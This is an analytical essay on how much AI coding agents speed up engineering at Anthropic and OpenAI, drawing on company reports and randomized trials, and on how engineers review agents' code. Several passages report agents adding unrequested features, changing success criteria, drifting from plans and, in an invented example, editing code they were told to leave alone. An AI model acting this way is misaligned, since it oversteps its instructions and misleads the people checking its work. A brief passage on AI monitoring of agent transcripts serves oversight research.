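The volume of code has grown much more since then. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code. It climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. This timing suggests that AI caused most of the increase.

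Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that a factor of eight is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It also says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines.

By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the merged code. Engineers may still have been writing as much code by hand as before, because the total volume had also increased. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and typed nearly all of them. In 2026 she merges 800 lines a day, and Claude writes 640 of them. If she types the other 160, she writes more by hand than she did in 2024. Her handwritten output falls below its old level only if Claude's share is above about 87.5%.

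The 80% figure probably understates Claude's true share. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, as saying that he had not made even small edits by hand for over two months. He put Claude's share for the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%". Engineers at Anthropic are therefore probably getting less practice at writing code, but the 80% figure alone doesn't establish this.

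Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude took about two hours to trace the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirm a fix. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days.

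That engineer could see whether the crashes had stopped, but success is often less obvious. A separate Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. This success rate, like those in the session logs, can therefore rise either because Claude makes fewer mistakes or because users notice fewer of them.

### Steering code that somebody else writes

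An engineer can shape a piece of code without typing any of it. Suppose she asks an agent to make a payment system retry when a bank doesn't respond. The agent writes 300 lines. She reads them and notices that the customer pays twice if the bank received the first request but its reply was lost. She explains how to prevent this, and the agent rewrites the change in 200 lines, which she merges. The AI wrote 100% of the merged code, but without her correction it would have overcharged customers.

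A count of lines of code also leaves out the work of deciding what to build, and people made about 70% of the planning decisions in Anthropic's session logs.

Anthropic has tested whether Claude could take over some of the decisions about where research should go next. It picked 129 moments in research sessions from early 2026 when the researcher had chosen a direction that turned out to be a detour. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

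This comparison favors the models, since Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude might still be useful as a second opinion, but a researcher in the middle of a session doesn't know whether she has gone wrong or made a strong choice.

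Checking may be harder to sustain than steering. If one colleague reads each change, engineers who merge eight times as much code also have eight times as much to review, so half an hour of review a day would become four hours at the same pace. Anthropic has responded by having Claude review every proposed change before it merges.

### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* covers everyone in the company's research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. In mid-August, they used 3.1 agent-workdays (each is eight hours of an agent's running time) for every workday of human labor.

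That comes to almost 25 hours of agent time per human workday. A single agent couldn't supply that much even if it ran day and night, so people must have been running several at once, at least on average. But the figure measures time, not output, so an agent that made no progress in eight hours counts as much as one that solved a problem in the same time.

AI use also varied widely among researchers. The median researcher used a little over $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000 worth. Most researchers therefore probably ran fewer agents than the average.

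OpenAI also had an AI model judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This means that on long tasks, people often steered the agent while it worked rather than only inspecting the result. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the model could not determine, which may also be the hardest for people to check.

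High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. That share may understate their influence on plans, because a decision takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. An agent could set the direction of a month's work in one sentence. But OpenAI says people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### How often agents finish alone

OpenAI published a second report in November under the same title, *Research acceleration*, with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates from it:

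| Human time the task would take | Agents succeeded without intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, the long computations in which a model learns, and in 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

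The 25% success rate on complex coding tasks in the second group counts only tasks that agents completed without intervention. The other 75% can include tasks that an agent finished with some help, and the September report suggests that such cases are common. The figure therefore doesn't show that agents failed 75% of the tasks, as Udinmwen (2026) states in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

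OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Such a change could produce a large rise even if the agents had not improved. In the invented example below, the agents' success rates stay fixed at 70% on monitoring tasks and 10% on difficult coding tasks.

| Invented month | Monitoring tasks | Coding tasks | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 20 | 80 | 14 + 8 = 22 |
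| October | 60 | 40 | 42 + 4 = 46 |

The agents had almost certainly improved as well, since OpenAI released stronger models during those months. Researchers also benefit from choosing tasks well, but that benefit comes from their own skill at delegating. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving old and new agents the same tasks.

More agent activity has not led to a matching increase in experiments. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, points out that in OpenAI's charts code per contributor rises steeply while experiments per researcher have nearly leveled off. OpenAI's September report lists computing power as one limit on progress, which could explain the difference. Researchers may also be using the extra code to prepare each experiment better, a benefit that the number of experiments would not reflect.

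The researchers OpenAI interviewed had mixed opinions of agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that they criticized agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas OpenAI asked about for GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

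### An outside estimate from public code

OpenAI develops Codex in a public repository, so the research group Epoch AI could study that work without the company's private records. It analyzed merged changes by 41 core contributors. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI, and Epoch took the middle estimate. It then spread those hours over the days the contributor had worked on the change.

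| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of unaided work | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, second (part) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| 2025, third | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 2025, fourth | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| 2026, first | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| 2026, second (part) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

A contributor-day is one person's work on one day. Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work by hand in a day, so if the estimates are right, the engineers must have had help on the days in the last column. Epoch compares the share of such days in the second quarter of 2026, 8%, with 2% a year earlier, but the earlier figure is only two days out of 101. The rise since late 2025, from about six days out of 578 to about 69 out of 844, is better evidence.

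The estimates are rough. For the median change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch adapted its method from METR (2026), which had checked its own version against only 34 tasks. That check doesn't apply to Epoch's version, because Epoch gave its models the finished code instead of the transcripts. If the estimates are always twice the true time, the level is wrong but the upward trend remains. If wordy AI code inflates the estimates by making the work look more difficult than it was, part of the trend could be an error too.

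Epoch treats the results as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The results for some days may also be too high because work is dated by when the code is saved. If an engineer designs a feature on Monday and saves all her code on Tuesday, the whole feature counts as Tuesday's work.

Even by this generous measure, three in four contributor-days in the latest quarter fell below 12 hours. AI may have helped a lot on some of those days, but the output on most of them was no more than a person could have produced in a long day.

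### Full delegation since 2025

In Anthropic's 2025 survey, more than half of respondents said they could fully delegate 0–20% of their work. There seems to be no later figure for that question. The closest is an index that grades how far Claude has taken over Anthropic's AI research and development, published in the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026).

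The index's scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that none of the work was fully autonomous and that over 90% was at least a collaboration between people and Claude. So at least 64% was collaboration that Claude did not lead.

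How the 26% compares with the survey depends on what full delegation means. If it means that nobody checks the work, the index's figure is zero. If it allows light checking, some of the 26% would qualify, but the index doesn't show how closely people supervise the work that Claude leads.

The index probably also uses a stricter standard than the engineers did in 2025. Some respondents said they could delegate more than 20% of their work, yet six months later Claude led less than 1% of the work. They may have delegated less than they thought they could, or counted tasks on which they still gave Claude substantial direction. The rise from 1% to 26% on the index is therefore better evidence of a change than any comparison with the survey.

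Claude supplied much of the data for the index. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. This method could miss informal supervision, because an engineer who spends an hour reading a change, finds nothing wrong and merges it may leave no written record of the time she spent.

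OpenAI's 46% is a share of only the tasks that researchers gave to agents, so it does not measure full delegation either. If researchers had handed over half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would have completed 23% of all such tasks without intervention. The researchers may also have checked every result afterwards, since that would not have counted as intervening.

Delegation can go much further when a computer can score the result. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so someone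 still had to ask whether a high score meant the method was useful.

AI also does most of the monitoring of these agents. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and pass only the 50 or so most urgent to people. This monitoring is for catching dangerous actions, not ordinary bugs, so it doesn't replace code review, but it shows how little of the agents' activity people can read.

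### What the companies stand to gain

Both companies sell coding agents, so claiming that their own engineers hardly write code any more is good advertising. They also choose which figures to publish and how to define them. Cherny's "pretty much 100%" is more impressive than the 80% that Anthropic could trace in its records, which is more impressive than 26% led by Claude and nothing fully autonomous.

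However, the companies can also have reasons to report low numbers. Rapid automation of AI research is one of the dangers their safety policies cover, so a high figure may bring stricter obligations. In a document published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version of the document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

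A large figure can also serve a political argument. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that OpenAI's September report appeared alongside an essay in which the company's chief scientist called for companies to slow down and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive has also called for a coordinated slowdown. It is therefore hard to tell whether a company's interests would push any particular number up or down.

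Findings that make a company's product look worse are easier to trust. OpenAI gained little commercially by reporting that agents needed help with most of the code for serving models, or that people stepped in during more than half of the successful long tasks. Counts of merged lines are also unlikely to be far off, though they are a poor measure of value. The success rates and the automation index are more informative, but both rely on a company's AI to grade work done by that company's AI.

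Independent researchers have so far had limited access to these records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI assistance. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

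## Trials of whether AI makes engineers faster

Company records show how much engineers produce with AI, but someone has to guess how long the same work would have taken without it. Randomized trials avoid that guess by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI and comparing the results. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks about equally hard on average.

Early trials found large gains. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which an AI assistant cut the time to write a basic web server by 56%. But that task was small and self-contained, and the model's training data probably included similar code. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three company experiments with 4,867 developers and reports that those with AI completed 26% more tasks, though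 the true figure could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%. Those developers used code completion rather than agents. The number of completed tasks can also rise because people split their work into smaller tasks.

### METR's first trial

METR designed its early-2025 trial to avoid both problems. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

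The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent. They recorded how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

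The developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, so splitting up their work or writing longer code with AI could not improve the result. They wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, so measuring output by lines of code would have made AI look very productive.

Across the 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, was 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, so METR corrected for this.

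The developers expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had. The table shows their estimates, and those of outside experts, in minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Forecast or result | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
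| Measured | 119 |

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they mainly misjudged the effect of AI. They may have felt faster because the work was easier. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing visible.

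Developers can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites an earlier trial on a simple, well-defined task, in which developers estimated their gain at about 35% but actually gained more. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore can't correct survey answers such as the threefold speed gain that the median respondent reported to METR in 2026.

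### Why AI slowed these developers down

The developers could always choose not to use AI. If they had known exactly when it would slow them down, and had cared only about speed, they would have been no slower than without it. So they must often have misjudged whether it would save time, or used it for other reasons.

METR examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including this optimism about AI. The other four were that the developers knew their projects very well, that the projects were large and complex, that AI lacked knowledge nobody had written down, and that it was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.

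Anthropic's engineers did some tasks themselves in 2025, rather than delegating them to AI, for similar reasons. Someone who has worked on a project for five years can do many tasks quickly, and would have to explain a lot to an AI before it could do them.

METR found evidence against some other possible causes. For example, developers who used a similar editor with and without AI were also slower with AI, so unfamiliar software probably didn't cause the slowdown. But the trial was too small to measure the effect of each cause, and METR describes this part of its analysis as speculative.

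Sixteen developers are also too few to show what AI did for engineers in general. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* assumes that the effect of AI varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, a repeat of the trial with the same AI could have found anything from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking 193% more. METR thought AI might already save a lot of time on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

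The tools were also much weaker than today's. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that the agent in the trial had limited abilities and that developers used it interactively instead of leaving it to work alone. The 19% figure is out of date, but the finding that experienced engineers can misjudge their own speed may well still hold.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

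METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller or newer projects, and they completed over 800 tasks in total. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
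|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither group's result establishes that AI saved time. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, disputes the use of the trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost. METR called its own data an unreliable signal, mainly because the data probably left out much of the work where AI helped most.

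More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI.

To see how this biases the result, suppose a developer has twelve tasks. Ten are in code she knows well, and AI shortens each from 2 hours to 1.8. The other two suit AI so well that it shortens each from 10 hours to 1.

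| Invented tasks | By hand | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks she submits | 20 hours | 18 hours | 10% |
| Two tasks she holds back | 20 hours | 2 hours | 90% |
| All twelve | 40 hours | 20 hours | 50% |

An engineer with twelve tasks may keep two of them out of a trial because AI would cut each from ten hours to one, and a coin flip could make her do them without it. The measured saving on the other ten is then 10%, although AI would halve the total time for all twelve. Randomizing more tasks doesn't correct this, because the trial still includes only the tasks she chooses to submit.

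An analysis that weighted every task equally would be less biased, because the two missing tasks make up half the hours her list would take by hand but only a sixth of the tasks on it. As with the dashboards, the 50% would also overstate AI's value to her if she would never have done those two tasks by hand.

The trial had other problems too:

- METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Someone who would put up with working by hand for $150 might refuse for $50, so the rise in refusals is not all due to better AI, though METR thinks most of it is.
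- Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. If an agent needs ten minutes of a developer's attention over an hour, she could record anything from ten minutes to sixty.
- Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it by hand, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the tasks that were going slowly, the remaining ones would make working by hand look faster than it was.

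METR thinks its estimates are probably too low overall, and that AI was likely helping these developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier. It considers the data only very weak evidence of how much more.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for larger gains within the data and found time savings of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer whom AI seemed to help most. This supports METR's view that the missing tasks lowered the estimate. But no reanalysis can recover the times for tasks that nobody submitted, and those may have been more extreme than any in the sample.

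### What the refusals show about reliance

The blog post that objected to the 18% claim concludes that developers have become so reliant on AI that they won't work without it. Some developers are indeed unwilling to work without AI, but it doesn't follow that they have lost the ability to do so.

The developer who avoided 20-hour tasks still expected to be able to finish them by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers may refuse to work without AI because they have lost skills, but those who had kept all their skills would also refuse if it saved them enough time.

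Comparing the ten returning developers' work without AI across the trials could not settle whether they had lost ability, because they chose different tasks each time and the trials were only months apart. Even if they had clearly slowed down, that would not show that they had become worse at finding errors in an agent's code.

The refusals are better evidence about practice. An engineer who won't do half of her tasks by hand for $50 an hour probably doesn't write much code by hand the rest of the time. This supports the premise that delegation removes practice, at least at writing code. It also suggests that companies could have trouble persuading engineers to work regularly without AI to maintain their skills.

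### Trials with newer AI

Trials can avoid refusals by letting everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that further trains an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

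Everyone had the same task, so nobody could withhold a task from the trial. But the pilot doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. A computer could also measure the task's result, so a gain of 1.8 times might not carry over to work with a less clear goal.

*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that includes people without AI, but has no published results yet. For a day in August, the researchers randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT services firm in India to work with no AI (849 people), GitHub Copilot with a small Claude model (2,977), or Copilot with both the small model and stronger Claude models (2,980). Everyone had seven hours for the same 14 programming tasks, and hidden tests graded the code.

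This design should reduce the problems in METR's second trial. The firm removed everyone's existing AI tools, and employees learned which group they were in only when they logged in. They could still give up after that, and a task with no submission scores zero, so someone who refuses to work without AI will look the same in the results as someone who can't.

The researchers also tested participants' coding knowledge beforehand, and they expect those who know more to gain more from AI. If they are right, losing coding knowledge would make AI less useful to an engineer. The estimated gains may be lower than in ordinary work because the researchers removed tasks that the strongest model could solve at the first attempt, which are the tasks engineers can most easily hand over.

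AI may still slow engineers down in specialized fields. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a two-day trial in which four experienced engineers worked on tasks from real robotics projects. They finished 14 of 21 tasks in time without AI, but only 4 of 21 with an agent that ran on the company's own computers. The agent could not access the virtual workstation where engineers see the robot, and it lacked spatial understanding. Four people are too few for a general conclusion, but these engineers, like those in METR's first trial, knew things about the task that the AI did not.

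A gain in speed could also disappear later if AI-written code is harder to change. Borg and colleagues (2025) tested this in an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with or without AI, and others then changed the resulting code. The researchers found no significant difference between changing code written with AI and code written without it. The developers used assistants such as Copilot and Cursor, so the result may not apply to code an agent wrote almost alone.

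These results are hard to combine into one estimate. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes across studies of AI coding assistants, though a typical study used about five. They conclude that AI can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

In studies of whole companies, the result depends heavily on what is measured. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times or not at all. This was not a randomized trial, so other changes at those firms could have affected the results. After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft engineers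 who took up agents merged about 24% more changes.

But Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in the number of tasks or projects firms finished, and their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. They attribute the difference to code review, which took longer after firms adopted agents. Reviewers also left more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

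## How engineers check the work of agents

Code review took longer after the firms in Chen and Stratton's study adopted agents, and review is only part of supervising an agent. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents on tasks from their own projects. The developers worked for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then drew diagrams of how they supervised the agents.

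### Seven stages of supervision

Park and colleagues started from Sheridan's five-stage account of supervisory control, which describes how people oversee machines such as autopilots and industrial robots. The supervisor chooses a goal and an approach (plan), turns them into commands (teach), and watches the machine run (monitor). If something goes wrong, she changes the commands or takes more direct control (intervene). Afterwards she reflects on what happened so she can plan better next time (learn).

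The developers' work with agents fitted seven stages better.

| Stage | What the developer does | In Sheridan's account |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goals and limits, and gives them to the agent | Plan and the first round of teach |
| Monitor | Watches the agent's reasoning, commands and edits | Monitor |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | No separate stage |
| Review | Checks the finished work | Part of monitor |
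| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Later rounds of teach |
| Manual fix | Corrects the work by hand | Part of intervene |
| Update assets | Records lessons in files that agents will use later | Learn |

The first round of teaching became part of planning because an agent can follow a plan written in ordinary language. While waiting, engineers might plan a task for another agent or watch YouTube.

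Suppose, for example, that an engineer asks an agent to add a button that exports invoices. Her plan describes the button and tells the agent to leave the payment code alone. The agent asks about cancelled invoices, so she revises the plan. She then watches it start work and stops it when she sees it editing the payment code anyway. After rewriting the plan with stricter limits, she leaves the agent running and turns to another task.

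When the agent finishes, all the tests pass, but she tries the button and finds that invoices in euros show a dollar sign. She explains the problem to the agent, watches it make the correction and reviews the result again. She fixes the button's misspelled label by hand because that is quicker than writing a prompt, then checks the page a third time. Finally, she adds a rule about the payment code to a file of instructions that agents read before each task.

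A better plan might have saved her some of this work, but she would still have had to do the review. In Park and colleagues' study, one developer said that a plan can't capture everything they intend. The agent guesses the rest, and developers see those guesses only when they review its work.

Park and colleagues explained Sheridan's stages to the developers before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced what they drew. The study also doesn't show how many errors the developers missed. The engineer with the invoice button reviewed the work three times, but she could have done all three reviews without reading any code.

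### What supervision demands

Park and colleagues then used the seven stages to analyze 102 Reddit threads with 12,912 comments from the summer of 2026. Most came from forums for users of Claude Code and Codex. They chose the threads with the most discussion of supervision, so the results show the range of people's problems and methods, not how common each one is.

The commenters struggled to make agents stick to what they were asked to do. Agents added features nobody had requested, changed the criteria for success, or drifted from the plan over a long session. Commenters also had to enforce quality standards, because code that worked could still be repetitive or full of needless safeguards. And they had to keep understanding a codebase they were no longer writing, which is why one person still coded the difficult architectural parts by hand.

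Many engineers responded by planning more. They specified what the agent must not do, which files it could change and which test would show that the work was finished. One said that good plans let agents run for days without interruption. Nobody has tested whether more planning reduces corrections, though, and a plan can prevent only the mistakes its writer foresees.

Other engineers had agents do some of the supervision. An agent might check for others that were stuck, or send code back to its author until it found nothing left to correct. Some used reviewers from several AI companies, hoping they would have different blind spots. Others ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, because a reviewer that looked for everything tended to give generic advice.

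Commenters also turned corrections they kept repeating into reusable instructions, such as a list of the agent's past mistakes. Some wrote small programs that run a check after every edit, even if the agent ignores its written instructions.

Engineers need to check these instructions too. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 238 instruction files in which over 99% departed from at least one recommended practice. The people who wrote the files rarely corrected flaws they had introduced early.

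### Supervisory engineering work

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, call this kind of work "supervisory engineering work". In October 2024 and again in April 2025, they surveyed professional software engineers who used AI assistants. The first survey had 158 eligible respondents and the second had 101, with 95 people answering both. Respondents said whether they spent more or less time on each of six tasks when they used AI.

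In April 2025, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code. The figure was already 80% in October, so most of the change happened before the study began. Reviewing code was the only task that took more time on average, and the increase was small (3.15 on a five-point scale where 3 means no change).

Among people who answered both times, no single task changed significantly. But when Vella and Blincoe grouped the tasks, they found a significant shift from creating code (designing, writing and restructuring it) toward verifying it (reviewing, testing and debugging).

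The term comes from the engineers' written answers. Many described directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it, which didn't fit neatly into any of the six tasks. Vella and Blincoe suggest that engineers may not think of judging an AI's suggestion as code review, which would explain why review time rose so little. They didn't measure how long supervisory work takes, so it may have used up most of the time engineers saved on writing code, or only a little of it.

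*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) cites the 82% figure as evidence of a shift toward increasingly autonomous development. The figure is weak evidence of such a shift, because the most common tools in the study were still ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Claude Code had been available as a preview for only two months when the second questionnaire went out.

In both questionnaires, 84% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. But among those who answered both, the share who said it had worsened their concentration, their mental workload or the feedback they got rose from 14% to 27%. Loss of concentration was the most common problem in this group. That could affect how well they check agents' work, since finding a subtle error takes sustained attention.

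### How many errors reviewers catch

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 measure how well people catch errors in AI-written code, and there seem to be no reliable catch rates by experience or by size of change. This gap is serious because the paradox of supervision is a claim about catch rates.

The closest evidence is an experiment in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions to code. The experiment varied how complex the code was and whether a label attributed it to a person or an AI. According to a summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but the label had no clear effect.

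This suggests that people miss more errors in the larger, more complicated changes that agents can now make, although each revision in the experiment was to a single snippet. Complexity also isn't the same as size, so a long change that repeats one simple edit in fifty files may be easier to check than ten lines of intricate calculation.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) planted faults in four short Python files and tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners who reviewed them. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some of it as AI-written. Participants looked at the code with that label for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements did not indicate that they read it more thoroughly. The researchers deliberately did not score how many faults participants found. An earlier study they cite linked longer looks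 at faulty code to finding more bugs, so the extra time may have helped.

About 45% of professionals surveyed in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) said they always checked AI-generated code before using it, and more experienced people reported checking more often. These answers don't show how well people check, since an expert who glances at every change could miss more than a beginner who tests half of them carefully.

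Latif and colleagues surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, and all but one had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. This figure doesn't measure how often developers catch bugs, since a developer who missed one bug in a thousand would give the same answer as one who missed half. Developers who read code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. Their understanding of the code depended less on seniority than on whether they had written it or it followed their team's conventions. If that is right, engineers who have agents write their code lose one of these two ways of understanding it, and shared conventions become more important.

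Experience may not stop programmers from trusting code that merely looks good. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers AI-generated solutions to a problem, some with explanatory comments and some without. The comments affected how closely programmers' own answers followed the AI's, whatever their level of expertise. But the experiment measured adoption, which is not a mistake when the solution is correct.

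### Whether reviewers relax over time

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 44% said they would withhold approval from an AI-written change if they still had doubts about it, compared with 19% for a human-written one. For AI-written changes, they were also more likely to rely on working through critical cases themselves and less likely to consider passing tests sufficient.

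Reviewers' behavior may differ from the attitudes in the survey. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in open-source projects during 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. In January, reviewers in these projects approved agents' changes less often than people's, which fits the survey. By June, their approval rate was about ten percentage points higher for agents' changes than for people's.

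Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit, since the reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to cut back on comments. But better code would have the same effect, because reviewers would find less to criticize and approve more of it. The coding agents were updated that year, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out better code as the explanation. The approval rate for human-written changes fell over the same months, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general, but that fits both explanations.

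To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how many errors the approved changes contained. Reviewers were right to relax if they approved more code and fewer errors turned up later.

### The review bottleneck

Agents write code faster than people can read it. Suppose a feature takes an engineer eight hours to write and a colleague two hours to review. If an agent writes it in one hour, the total falls from ten hours to three, and review's share of the work rises from a fifth to two thirds. Even if the agent wrote it instantly, the two hours of review would remain, so the team could finish the feature at most five times as fast.

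The delay gets worse when a team uses the time it saves to start more features. A reviewer who can read ten changes a day but receives twelve will have 40 changes waiting after 20 working days, and a new one will wait four days. Yu and colleagues found that in the open-source projects they studied, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience with agents. They think this probably reflects longer queues rather than slower reading.

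AI-written changes can also take more discussion. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing AI-written code than human-written code. Asking an AI to explain the code doesn't necessarily help. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI assistance increased the workload of understanding code, regardless of the code's size or the reader's experience, because people also had to compare the AI's answers with their own understanding.

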